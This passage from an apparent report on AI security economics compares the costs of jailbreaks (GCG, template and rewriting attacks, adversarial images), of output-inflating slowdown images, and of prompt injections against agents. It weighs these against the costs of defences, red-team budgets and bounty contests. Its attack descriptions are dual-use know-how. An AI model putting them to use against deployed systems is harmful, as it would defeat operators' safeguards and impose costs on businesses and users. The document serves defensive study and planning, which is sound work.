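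The image attack processed 1,024 tokens per pass, compared with 20 for the text attack, but needed less computation overall. Rando and colleagues estimated that the image attack added computation equal to 400,000 single-token forward passes through the model, compared with 1.06 million for the text attack. On the 7-billion-parameter model they attacked, this cost 1.1 cents for the image and 3 cents for the text. The text attack, GCG, succeeded on 63.8 per cent of requests, slightly fewer than the image attack with the imitation in place. The researchers had not optimised either method for efficiency, so the cost ratio could change with better code.

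### Text is cheap to attack too

An attacker can jailbreak a text model without GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared GCG with two simpler methods on ten open text models. One uses another language model to rewrite a refused request, and the other puts the request into ready-made templates, such as a role-play. Their measure, compute to 50 per cent risk, is the average number of operations spent per request by the time half of the requests have succeeded, including those used by the model that judges the answers.

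The table gives their results for Tulu3-8B-DPO, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

| Attack | Operations to 50% risk | Cost of those operations | Success within ten queries | Cost per success, from chip time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 521 × 10^12 | 0.11 cents | 52% | 9–28 cents |
| Rewriting by another model | 80 × 10^12 | 0.02 cents | 75% | 1–2 cents |
| Templates | 41 × 10^12 | 0.01 cents | 67% | 1–2 cents |

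The last column is the better guide to actual cost. Ehghaghi and colleagues needed 3 to 10 hours on one L40S to run GCG on 200 requests, and half an hour to an hour for each of the other methods. The table uses the H100's hourly rate for these runs, which is too high for an L40S. GCG on a model of this size is probably near the top of its range, because larger models took longer.

Discrete tokens therefore increase the computation that gradient attacks need, but template attacks on the same model can still succeed with less. This gap grows with model size. From the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to the 7-billion-parameter one, the computation needed to reach 50 per cent risk rose twentyfold for GCG, a gradient attack, but less than threefold for templates. Templates work through the meaning of their words, as narrative framing does in speech, and neither requires small numerical changes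 to the input.

Training choices also affected how hard the model was to attack. At an earlier stage of Tulu3's training, neither GCG nor the rewriting method reached 50 per cent risk within ten queries. Later training, which was meant to improve the model, made it easier to attack. This difference cannot be due to continuous inputs, because all the inputs were text.

In *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that images are the weaker input because they are continuous. In their experiment, adding random noise to a picture changed a model's output more than replacing words with synonyms. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, a smaller change to an image than to text might be enough to change a model's answer. Both the experiment and the proof assume that a text attacker can only substitute synonyms, but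 an attacker using templates can rewrite the whole request. The results therefore show that small changes are more dangerous in images, but not that text is harder to attack.

### Where continuity affects the defender

Continuous inputs do rule out some cheap defences. GCG's added tokens look like gibberish, so an operator can detect them by measuring perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. In the tests by Rando and colleagues, GCG raised the average perplexity per token while the jailbreak images lowered it, so a perplexity filter would miss the images. It would also miss templates written in ordinary sentences.

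A defence inside the model can work against both image and text attacks. Rando and colleagues tested Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. Although the training used only text, it cut the success rate of image jailbreaks from about 70 per cent to between 0 and 4 per cent, and that of GCG, a text attack, from 64 to 10 per cent. The attackers had access to the protected model's weights. But many defences with similar early results have later failed, so these figures probably overstate the protection.

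The operator can also benefit from continuous inputs, because adversarial training uses the same gradients as the attack. A ten-step image attack and the training update that follows take about as much computation as 33 forward passes. With GCG as Ehghaghi and colleagues ran it, ten steps and an update would take about 1,300 forward passes, or 40 times as much computation for inputs of the same length. In the linear case, the formula gives the worst perturbation exactly, so the operator does not need to search for it.

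Luo and colleagues note that continuous sound features preserve tone and emotion but give attackers more to manipulate. Switching to a short list of sound tokens could therefore give an operator some protection but make the model less sensitive to how people speak.

### A model that seemed to resist

Some image models appear to resist attack despite their continuous inputs. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) tried to make four open models describe a different picture from the one shown. With ε at 0.05, or about 13/255, they succeeded 41 per cent of the time on Granite-Vision but only 2 per cent on Phi-3.5-Vision. They call Phi highly robust to this kind of attack.

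On another of the models, the attack took about 100 seconds of H100 time per image, which costs 8 cents. If Phi takes as long, each success costs about $4, compared with 20 cents for Granite. An operator might take this as a reason to choose Phi.

But the low success rate more likely reflects a weak attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises researchers to check that an attack succeeds more often as ε increases, since with no limit on ε the attacker could replace the picture with the target. When Zini and colleagues raised ε to 0.20, which allows each colour value to move by a fifth of its full range, success on Phi instead fell slightly, to 1.6 per cent.

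The attack also made Phi give a wrong description 93 to 97 per cent of the time. The perturbation could therefore change Phi's description, but could not make it match the chosen picture. The attack used only 50 steps and matched features inside the image encoder, and the researchers had to adapt it to each model's design. In Phi's case, they may have matched features that the language model hardly uses.

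Wang and colleagues used a stronger attack on a related model, a Phi-3 vision model. They computed gradients through the whole model and made it produce exact sentences of their choice 78 to 96 per cent of the time, depending on the user's question. On another model, LLaVA, standard projected gradient descent failed at this task, and they succeeded only after changing the optimisation method. The Phi versions may differ, so Phi-3.5-Vision may not be equally weak, but the result makes robustness a poor explanation for the 2 per cent.

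A model can also resist an attack because it lacks an ability the attack requires. In *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025), the attacker asks the target model which of two altered pictures looks more like the desired object and uses the answers to improve the attack. The attack failed on Qwen and Llama models because they could not make the comparison reliably. Such protection could disappear when the operator upgrades to a better model.

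### When the perturbation comes first

Artists sometimes use perturbations to protect their work. Before publishing a picture, they alter it with a tool such as Glaze, from the University of Chicago, so that an AI model trained on it will not learn their style properly. Here the artist makes the perturbation, and the company training the model tries to defeat it.

A perturbation can disrupt a model that the artist knows in advance. Wang and colleagues altered 874 paintings by Van Gogh so that open models would describe them with nonsense. This worked for 78 to 90 per cent of the pictures with ε at 4/255, and for 93 to 99 per cent at 16/255. They had each model's weights and did not report trying to remove the perturbations. Their method also transferred poorly between different kinds of model, which is a serious problem for an artist who cannot know what a company will train next year.

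The artist cannot update copies of a picture that others have saved, so the company can wait for a better removal tool and then use it on every picture it has collected. Researchers have already removed several such protections with standard upscaling and purification tools. Cleaning a million protected pictures with the purifier DiffCAP would cost $900 at the 0.09 cents per picture estimated earlier. If the company could not tell which pictures were protected and cleaned a billion instead, it would pay $900,000.

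The artist therefore has two things that usually favour an attacker: small changes can do a lot of damage, and the other side may have to clean everything. Even so, the artist tends to lose, which suggests that moving last is a large advantage. The comparison is imperfect, because a company can train on slightly blurred pictures and tolerate some failures, while an operator may suffer serious harm from one successful attack. Disrupting future training is also harder than fooling a finished model.

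### Three sources of the asymmetry

The advantage of moving last does not depend on the kind of input. If L is the defender's loss, θ the defence and δ the attack, then

max over δ of [ min over θ of L ] ≤ min over θ of [ max over δ of L ].

The attacker usually chooses an attack on a deployed model after seeing the defence. The defender's loss is then never lower than it would be if the defender chose after seeing the attack, whether the inputs are pixels, sounds or words.

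The table separates this advantage from the other two by asking what would change if each disappeared.

| Source of the asymmetry | If it disappeared | Dependence on continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry: many small changes add up | Jailbreaks would take about 2.7 times as much computing, and hardening might cost less accuracy | Strong |
| Order of moves: the attacker sees the defence first | Defences would face only attacks not designed for them | None |
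| Payment on all traffic: the operator cannot tell which inputs are hostile | In the earlier example of a service with 10 million images a day, checking only the 100 attacks would cut the daily bill from $10,000 to 10 cents | Weak |

The factor of 2.7 comes from one comparison on one model family, so it could be quite different elsewhere. If it applied to an adversarial image that costs 39 cents to compute, the cost would rise to only about $1.05. That would not deter an attacker who expects to gain $100, and it would not reduce what the operator pays to check ordinary traffic.

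The order of moves has a larger effect, and the twelve broken text defences described earlier show that it matters even without continuous inputs. Carlini and colleagues argue that operators cannot expect to keep a defence's design secret and should assume attackers know how it works. An operator can still keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot extract it through queries. Fresh random noise for each request meets both conditions and gives the operator a limited way to move last, because the attacker can prepare for noise in general but not for the particular noise the next request will receive.

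The cost of screening all traffic depends more on the size of each input than on whether it is continuous. A guard model does 14 times as much work on a 700-token image as on a 50-token message, but a long document would take even more. False refusals, which often cost more than the computing, also occur with text.

Continuity matters most when an attacker wants a model to misperceive a picture or recording without a person noticing. Adversarial training has the best record against such attacks, but its main drawback is that it makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Better training methods might reduce that loss, since people see accurately and most of these small changes don't fool them. Removing the advantage that continuity gives attackers would save the operator much less against jailbreaks, because attackers also have cheap methods that rely on the meaning of the input.

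## Slowdown inputs and the price of image and audio access

A slowdown image costs the operator money by making the model write far more than the task needs. Tests on open models have produced answers hundreds of times the normal length, but on commercial services the increase was 38 to 82 per cent. A simple limit on answer length prevents most of the loss.

### Making a model keep writing

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token takes another forward pass. It stops when it produces an end token or reaches the output cap, the maximum length its operator allows. An attacker who has the weights can use projected gradient descent to make the end token less likely at every position.

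Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*, used altered images to make four open models write longer answers, with ε at 8/255. They also pushed the models towards varied and unpredictable text, because a model that begins its usual caption tends to end it in the usual place. Answers became 7.87 times longer on one set of 1,000 photographs and 8.56 times longer on another. The multiples are high partly because the normal captions had only 8 to 64 tokens.

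One such image took 442 seconds to compute on an A100, which costs 36 cents at the H100's price. Each use made the target model run for an extra 7.5 seconds, which costs the operator 0.6 cents. The attacker has to use the image about 59 times before the operator's extra cost exceeds the attacker's. A weaker image, computed in 100 steps instead of 1,000, reaches that point after about 15 uses.

Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LingoLoop Attack*, found that models are more likely to stop after punctuation than after an adjective, and focused the attack on the points where stopping was most likely. They also shrank the model's internal vectors, which tends to make it repeat itself. On the open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with answers capped at 1,024 tokens, the attack raised the average length from 67 tokens to 1,020, compared with 395 for Gao and colleagues' method.

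The effect is weaker on models other than the one used to compute the image. Images computed on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model made a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model write 1.8 times as much as usual. Fu and colleagues also sent 50 images to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote 22.7 and 30.6 per cent more words, respectively, than they did for images made with the earlier method. Those percentages compare two attacks, so the increase over ordinary images may be larger.

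### Attacks without the weights

*VLMInferSlow* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) estimated the gradient from repeated queries instead of computing it directly. Over 500 rounds per image, the attack lengthened the answers of four older open models by 52 to 128 per cent on one set of photographs. In the most extreme case, response time rose by 106 per cent and energy use by 115 per cent. The attack needs the probabilities the model gives to possible tokens, which a service may not reveal.

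A newer attack needs only the finished answer. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoPatch*, placed small patches on a picture, kept the ones that produced the longest answers, and varied them again. The patches covered at most 5 per cent of the picture. In November 2026 they reported results for three commercial services, with no more than 500 queries to each:

| Service | Increase in answer length | Response time compared with normal |
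|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 81.5% | 2.25 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 42.4% | 1.82 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.6% | 2.29 times |

Larger models took more queries to attack. In the Qwen3-VL family, making a model's output reach the 1,024-token cap took an average of 312 queries for the 2-billion-parameter model and 1,093 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

Video may be more exposed to slowdown attacks. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes VidDoS, a universal patch for continuous video streams. The patch increased the output of three video models more than 205-fold and their response time more than 15-fold.

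### Who pays for the extra words

Suppose an attacker sends 10,000 slowdown images to a service whose normal answer has 200 tokens. The table compares the increase measured on Gemini 3.1 Pro with a worst case where every answer reaches a 4,000-token cap. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists that model's output at $12 per million tokens. For the subscription, the table uses Ornn's estimate that running open models costs $0.12 to $0.35 per million tokens.

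| Tariff | Who pays for the extra output | Answers 42% longer | Answers fill the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | The provider | $0.10–$0.30 | $5–$13 |
| Price per token | The attacker | $10 | $456 |
| A business accepts outsiders' images and rents the model | The business | $10 | $456 |

The subscription figures would be higher for a model that costs more to run, but a $20 monthly fee would still cover a good part of them. Fu and colleagues regard free web services as the main target because the attacker pays nothing there, and argue that a few long requests could occupy much of a provider's hardware. Their timings overstate that danger because they ran one request at a time, which leaves most of the chip idle, while a commercial server handles many requests together. This is why their attack on a 7-billion-parameter model cost about $15 per million extra tokens on an H100,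 at least 40 times Ornn's estimate. Running out of capacity at busy times is a more serious risk for the provider than the computing bill.

When the provider charges per token, an attacker with a paid account gains nothing by lengthening their own answers. The business in the last row is the one exposed. For example, an insurer that lets anyone upload a photograph of a damaged car pays the provider for every token, while the uploader pays nothing.

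Even there, the measured attack is a poor investment. A normal request to Gemini 3.1 Pro costs about 0.5 cents and the longer answer adds 0.1 cents, so uploading about 2,000 extra ordinary photographs would do the same damage as altering 10,000. Finding one working image with 500 queries costs about $2.50 in fees, so the attacker must use it roughly 2,500 times to cost the business as much. Outsiders who can also write the prompt don't need a perturbation, because they can ask for a long answer.

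### Caps and spending limits

With a cap in place, the most one request can cost is

image price + output cap × price per output token.

At Gemini 3.1 Pro's prices, the cap determines how quickly an attacker can use up a daily budget of $100:

| Output cap | Highest cost per image | Images needed to spend $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 0.5 cents | 20,100 |
| 500 tokens | 0.9 cents | 11,700 |
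| 4,000 tokens | 5.1 cents | 1,980 |
| 32,000 tokens | 38.7 cents | 259 |

A high cap on output tokens is dangerous because a model caught in a loop may not stop on its own. Fu and colleagues computed slowdown images under a cap of 2,048 tokens, then raised the cap to 32,000. The average answer grew to more than 23,000 tokens, compared with fewer than 70 for ordinary pictures. The cap also has to include hidden reasoning, since Google Cloud charges for reasoning as output.

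Gao and colleagues object that caps are impractical because some users want one sentence and others want a detailed description. This is a problem for a general assistant, but a business with one narrow task can set a low cap. The insurer's system, for example, might need only 100 tokens to describe the damage.

A spending limit protects the budget, but once attackers have used up the $100, honest customers can't use the service until the next day. A separate limit for each customer reduces this problem, although an attacker can open several accounts.

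Penalising repeated words is less dependable than capping answer length. When Xing and colleagues applied such a penalty, answers to slowdown inputs became 45 per cent shorter on one model and 66 per cent shorter on another. The penalty also changed 94 of 100 ordinary answers on the first model and 51 of 100 on the second. In tests by Fu and colleagues, similar penalties did not shorten answers to slowdown inputs.

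### What providers charge for images and sound

Providers charge for images and recordings by the token. The table gives published prices per million input tokens.

| Model | Text | Images | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | $4.00 | $5.00 | $32.00 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1-mini | $0.60 | $0.80 | $10.00 |

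The Gemini prices are from August 2026, and the other two are from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, as of late November. In May, Google still charged twice as much for audio as for images on an earlier Flash-Lite model. By August, it charged a single rate for the newer one, which also has a free tier.

The price of a request also depends on its number of tokens. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Vertex AI*, from June 2025, counts 1,290 tokens for an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and 25 for each second of audio. If audio is counted the same way for newer models, a minute of it costs 0.3 cents on Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI charges 5 cents a minute for its live voice model, GPT-Live-1, plus the cost of any other model it calls. The 2 cents assumed earlier is between these two prices.

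OpenAI lists separate prices for web search, file storage and other tools but not for screening inputs, so it presumably recovers the cost of screening through its general prices. Google Cloud does not charge for requests that return an error. If its safety checks reject an image by returning an error, Google pays for the check, but the customer would still pay for a refusal written as an ordinary answer.

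### What each defence would add

The next table adds the defence costs estimated earlier to the price of one image with a 200-token answer. It includes Claude Mythos 5.1, for which Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Lilly Tech Systems' *Vision Input Cost Estimator*, a third-party guide, puts the same image at about 1,400 tokens on Claude models.

| Defence | Added cost | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (0.09 cents) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.50 cents) | Claude Mythos 5.1 (2.4 cents) |
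|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 0.02 cents | 23% | 4% | 0.8% |
| Purifier (DiffCAP) | 0.09 cents | 101% | 18% | 4% |
| Smoothing, 1,000 copies through an encoder | 0.07 cents | 79% | 14% | 3% |
| Smoothing, 1,000 copies through an 8-billion-parameter model | 2.3 cents | 2,600% | 460% | 96% |

Running the guard on gpt-6-luna, OpenAI's cheapest listed general model, would cost a similar amount. The model is priced at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, so reading an image of 1,290 tokens and writing 200 tokens about it would cost 0.023 cents.

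The same defence can double the price of using a cheap model but barely change the price of using an expensive one. Smoothing is an exception for a business that rents its model and has no access to the encoder, because it would have to send all 1,000 noisy copies of each image to the provider. This would cost about $5 per image on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

For live speech, the guard that checks once a second costs about 0.7 cents a minute. That would add 14 per cent to the price of GPT-Live-1, but it is more than twice the price of the audio on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

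These figures leave out false refusals, which cost five times as much as the guard's computing in the report's first example of a defended service.

### Who should pay for protection

None of the prices above is for protection against altered images or recordings. Providers publish higher prices for some sensitive uses and special handling. The effects described below are inferences from those prices and the earlier cost estimates.

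The simplest arrangement is to spread the cost of a guard over all users. Checking 10 million images a day costs $2,000, or 0.02 cents per image, which is 4 per cent of the price of a Gemini 3.1 Pro request. If 100 of the images are attacks, the attackers pay 2 cents and honest users pay the rest, including those who only process their own files. The price does not deter attackers, though the guard may stop some of them.

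Charging more only for risky uses would spare most honest users the extra charge. Suppose 5 per cent of images come from strangers and only those go through the purifier. Customers who accept strangers' images would then pay 18 per cent more per request on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the others would pay nothing extra. A business worried about its own losses has a reason to declare that it accepts strangers' images, but someone planning a jailbreak has none, so the provider would have to check how customers use the service.

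OpenAI charges twice as much for gpt-6-cyber, a cybersecurity model for approved customers, as for gpt-6-astra, its most expensive general model. It does not attribute the difference to the cost of defence. Approval also doesn't always raise the price. OpenAI bills Daybreak Blue, a vetted cybersecurity service, at the ordinary rates for the model it uses.

Deposits would put more of the cost on attackers who use their own accounts. In the earlier Best-of-N example, 10,000 attempts used up 1,429 accounts, so a $50 deposit that the provider keeps after confirmed abuse would add about $71,000 to the cost of the attack. If a provider with 100,000 honest customers wrongly kept the deposits of one in 1,000, those customers would lose $5,000 in total. Customers who cannot spare $50 might not sign up.

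A deposit also fails when the account holder is the victim. If an assistant opens a hostile image on a web page, the request comes from the user's account, and the attacker has no deposit to lose. Deposits would also be harder to introduce under some current billing arrangements, since customers who buy Anthropic's service through Amazon's cloud must pay after use.

A hardened tier would let customers choose a more resistant model at a higher price. OpenAI and Anthropic already charge 10 per cent more for special handling, OpenAI for processing in a chosen region and Anthropic for processing only in the United States. A 10 per cent surcharge on a Gemini 3.1 Pro request would raise 0.05 cents, enough to pay for the guard but not the purifier. On a Claude Mythos 5.1 request, it would pay for both.

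The price of a hardened tier also depends on how many customers choose it. The full adversarial training estimated earlier cost $98,400. Spread over a year at 10 million images a month, that is 0.08 cents per image if every image uses the hardened model, but 8.2 cents if only 1 per cent do. Customers who stay on the standard model avoid the hardened model's loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures.

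A hardened tier would help protect a bank that fears altered cheques or an assistant that reads strangers' web pages. It would not stop users who want to jailbreak the model, because they would choose the ordinary tier. Defences against jailbreaks therefore have to cover every tier, and honest users will pay for most of them.

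## Red-teaming budgets and decisions about deployment

An operator can also leave a model undefended, or release it with fewer abilities. The cheapest choice depends on how many attacks to expect, what testing has shown and how much damage one successful attack could do.

### When not defending is rational

Samsinger and colleagues, whose cost accounts appeared earlier, treated this decision as a game. The attacker chooses whether to attack, and the operator chooses between an ordinary model and a hardened one, neither knowing the other's choice. The attacker's side is the break-even rule given earlier, expressed as a minimum success rate, p. With m as the cost of an attempt, V as the value of a success and K as the penalty for a failure, attacking is profitable when

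p > (m + K) / (V + K).

If an attempt costs 40 cents, a success is worth $100 and failure has no penalty, attacking is profitable on average at any success rate above 0.4 per cent. If the attacker loses a $5 account with every failure, the threshold rises to 5.1 per cent. Samsinger and colleagues expect the threshold to be close to zero in practice, because few attackers are punished.

For the operator, suppose hardening lowers accuracy by a percentage points on ordinary inputs and raises it by b points on attacked ones. If both models cost the same to run and all errors are equally bad, hardening is worthwhile only when the hostile share of inputs is above

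a / (a + b).

Light hardening of an image encoder lowered its score on ordinary images by 8 points and raised its score on attacked images by 18, which gives the threshold of 31 per cent mentioned earlier. The best strength of defence also depends on the share of inputs that are hostile. In one set of published models that Samsinger and colleagues examined, the ordinary model was best when that share was below about 10 per cent, a mildly hardened one between 10 and 30 per cent, and a more strongly hardened one above that.

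In the most likely outcome, the attacker attacks every input within reach, and the operator still leaves the model undefended because those inputs are too few. Samsinger and colleagues think the attacker could realistically reach as little as 1 per cent of inputs.

The game has a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides vary their choices, only if attacks are profitable against the ordinary model and unprofitable against the hardened one. The ordinary encoder was wrong on 62 per cent of attacked pictures and the hardened one on 44 per cent. If each attempt costs 40 cents, a success would therefore have to be worth between 65 and 91 cents for a mixed equilibrium to exist. If a success were worth 80 cents, the operator would use the ordinary model a third of the time, and attackers would alter 31 per cent of all inputs. Samsinger and colleagues doubt that the mixed equilibrium matters in practice,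 since a small change by either side gives the other a reason to stop mixing.

If a successful attack is h times as harmful as an ordinary mistake, the threshold falls to a / (a + hb). For light hardening, the threshold is 0.44 per cent of images when h is 100 and 0.0044 per cent, or one image in 22,500, when h is 10,000.

An operator can also rationally choose not to defend a model if attacks are unprofitable even against the unhardened version. Instead of hardening the model, the operator can make attacks unprofitable by reducing what a successful attack is worth or increasing what attackers lose when they fail.

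### Misjudging the attacker's budget

These calculations require an estimate of what attackers will spend. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) studies models that read tables, such as a bank's records of payment amounts and devices. It limits the attacker by a sum of money instead of ε. The attacker can make any change the budget covers, however visible, and the operator trains the model to resist all such changes.

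The operator doesn't need to know the attacker's costs exactly, but the protection covers only attackers whose costs are at least as high as assumed. If a bank trains its model against attackers who spend up to $10, the training offers no assurance against an attacker who spends $50. The hardened image encoders described earlier had the same problem when attackers used a larger ε than the one used in training.

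An attacker's budget also depends on how much a success is worth, since a fraudulent payment of $2,000 justifies more spending than one of $200. Kireev and colleagues found that a defence that treats every example as equally important can make a model less robust against attackers who value some examples more. Defences designed around the attacker's profit worked well against both these attackers and those who value all examples equally. An operator can therefore start by assuming that an attacker will spend almost as much as a success is worth.

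### What a clean test can establish

Suppose a tester makes n independent attempts and all of them fail. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives an upper bound of about

3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 95 per cent confidence, 300 failures put the success rate below 1 per cent, and 30,000 put it below 0.01 per cent.

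The table shows what both tests cost on Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The agent's task is assumed to use 50,000 input and 2,000 output tokens. The labour row uses the pace of a public bug bounty for an earlier model, Claude Fable 5. SC Media reported that the bounty drew about 100,000 attempts in an estimated 1,000 hours, or 36 seconds per attempt.

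| Expense | Per attempt | 300 attempts | 30,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image with a 200-token answer | 1.9 cents | $6 | $576 |
| One task by an agent | 48 cents | $144 | $14,400 |
| Expert labour, if people make the attempts | $1.25 | $375 | $37,500 |

An operator can choose n, the number of red-team attempts, based on the loss it will accept. If it expects 1,000 attacks a month and each success would cost $1,000, then 300 attempts without a success bound the expected loss at $10,000 a month, and 30,000 bound it at $100.

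The bound holds only if future attacks resemble the tested ones. An adaptive attacker looks for a case that works and then repeats it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes an automated attacker that made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where the model operated a computer's graphical interface. With extended thinking on, 0.54 per cent of the 2,800 attempts succeeded. All the successes were in one scenario, where the success rate was therefore about 7.5 per cent.

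A tester who had left out that scenario would have seen 2,600 attacks fail and calculated an upper bound of 0.12 per cent on the success rate. For an attacker looking for a weak scenario, the relevant sample size is the 14 scenarios tested. Finding one weak scenario in 14 is consistent with up to 30 per cent of similar scenarios being weak.

The attack method may also change. In the same card's coding test, Anthropic tuned the attacker on earlier models and then used it on Opus 5, so the low success rates are weaker evidence of how well Opus 5 would resist an attacker who studies it directly.

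### Success by number of attempts

A single success rate doesn't show how much an attacker gains by trying repeatedly, so some developers now report several rates. The first two rows of the table pair single-attempt rates from the July 2026 card with the 15-attempt rates mentioned earlier. The third row comes from a different test, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The last column shows the result expected if every attempt had the same, independent chance of success.

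| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | Several, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |

Repeated attempts on the same target succeed less often than they would if each attempt were independent, probably because some scenarios resist nearly every attack. On GPT-5.6 Sol, an attacker needs about 32 attempts per success when making one attempt on each of many targets, and as many as 75 when making up to 15 attempts on each. For Opus 5, the figures are 500 and up to 750. At 48 cents per attempt, a success costs $15 to $36 on GPT-5.6 Sol and $240 to $360 on Opus 5. An attacker with no particular target therefore does better by switching to a new one after each failure.

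The benchmark behind the July figures included images only in a limited sense. Anthropic says it covers computer use through a graphical interface, as well as coding and other tools, but gives no separate result for each. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition on which the benchmark builds. In that competition, computer-use agents worked from screenshots, but participants attacked them by writing text that then appeared on the screen. The figures therefore cover readable instructions inside images, and are not evidence about pixel perturbations or sound.

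The results also come from a fixed set of 1,130 attacks, which the testers chose for working on several models. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, while its competitors' public services may have had some.

An operator needs separate attack success rates for each interface through which a model can be attacked. In the competition, attacks succeeded 3.13 per cent of the time against computer-use agents and 4.82 per cent against agents using text-based tools, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost twice as vulnerable in computer use as with text-based tools. VentureBeat reported a larger gap for Claude Opus 4.6. In a coding setting, all 200 attempts failed. In a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and by the 200th attempt the breach rate reached 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

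### What red teaming has cost

The best public estimate of the price of testing models with images comes from a contest that Gray Swan, an AI security company, held in March and April 2025. The company's *Picture Perfect Jailbreaks*, by Croft, reports 14,448 confirmed jailbreaks of six models that accept images. The table compares this contest with two on AI agents, one described by Dziemian and colleagues and the other by Zou, Lin and colleagues in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. The prize figure for the contest in Zou, Lin and colleagues comes from Gray Swan's list of contests.

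| Contest | Prize pool | Attempts | Successes | Prize money per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image jailbreaks | $60,000 | 193,309 | 14,448 | $4.15 |
| Attacks on agents (Zou and colleagues) | $171,800 | 1.8 million | Over 60,000 | Under $2.87 |
| Hidden instructions for agents (Dziemian and colleagues) | $40,000 | 271,588 | 8,648 | $4.63 |

Prize money understates the cost of the labour. At 36 seconds per attempt, the image contest took about 1,900 hours, which would cost $242,000 at the assumed expert rate, four times the prize pool. Having a person spend one minute judging each of the 41,233 submitted entries would have added $86,000 at the same rate. Gray Swan used both AI and human judges, and the hardest cases, which involved optical illusions, took the most time.

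Jailbreaks cost far more to find in well-guarded models. The Fable 5 bounty produced no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on particular tasks. At the assumed rate of $125 an hour, its 1,000 hours of testing would cost $125,000, or $62,500 per jailbreak. A private bounty drew 2,000 submissions but no jailbreaks. This testing seems to have mainly involved requests for help with cyberattacks, so it is a poor guide to the cost of finding weaknesses in image or audio processing.

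Other published figures are harder to convert into a price. *Pushing the Limits of Safety* (2025) describes a competition in which 86 teams attacked multimodal models with combinations of images and text, both with and without access to the weights. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that OpenAI's top bounty rose to nearly $172,000 in November 2026, but that bounty is for exceptional security flaws in general. No one appears to have published a comparable prize pool or count of hours for audio attacks alone.

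Skilled testers may also become more expensive. Matt Fredrikson, chief executive of Gray Swan, says that good red-teamers could usually jailbreak even the best-guarded chatbots of 2024 within about a day (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). That would be $1,000 of labour at the assumed rate. Attacks on agents now require more technical skill, and he says fewer people are able and willing to make them. Gray Swan's October 2026 contest, on instructions hidden in content that agents read, offered $300,000 in prizes.

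### Dividing a testing budget

Retesting should be funded first, because a new model can be more vulnerable to attack than the one it replaces. In Anthropic's browser test, with extended thinking and without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 0.93 per cent of the time on Claude Sonnet 5, 3.70 per cent on Opus 5 and 29.7 per cent on Mythos 5. In the coding test, the rate was below 0.6 per cent for all three. An operator who relied on the coding results to upgrade from Sonnet 5 to Mythos 5 would have missed a thirtyfold increase in the success rate of browser attacks.

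Suppose an operator has $100,000 a year for red-teaming and makes four releases in that time. For each release, it reruns known attacks in 20 scenarios, with 300 attempts in each, and pays for three days of expert work to adapt them. The attempts cost $2,880 at 48 cents each and the expert work costs $3,000, for a total of $5,880 per release, or $23,520 a year. Making 30,000 attempts in every scenario would cost $288,000 per release, so the operator should reserve tests of that size for the one or two most harmful actions.

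The remaining $76,480 goes to new attacks. The operator can first spend $10,000 each on experts and automated search, then compare the cost per new weakness. If ten days of expert work find four weaknesses and the search finds ten, each weakness costs $2,500 to find with experts and $1,000 with the search. The operator should then keep funding the search in $10,000 steps until its cost per weakness rises above $2,500. When some weaknesses are much more harmful than others, the operator should weight them by expected loss. Testing should stop when finding the next weakness would cost more than the loss it would probably cause if left unfixed until the next release.

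Testers should count weaknesses rather than successful attempts, since a search can produce thousands of variants of one attack. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 successful attacks that used nearly the same template, across 21 scenarios and nine models. Successful attacks also kept arriving at a roughly constant rate throughout their competition, so a steady supply does not show that testers are still finding new weaknesses.

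Some of the first $20,000 should go to each method, even if one looks cheaper, because they find different weaknesses. The winner of the image contest met every goal by making small adjustments to a single role-play template. An operator who relied only on contests might never test for pixel perturbations, which only software can compute.

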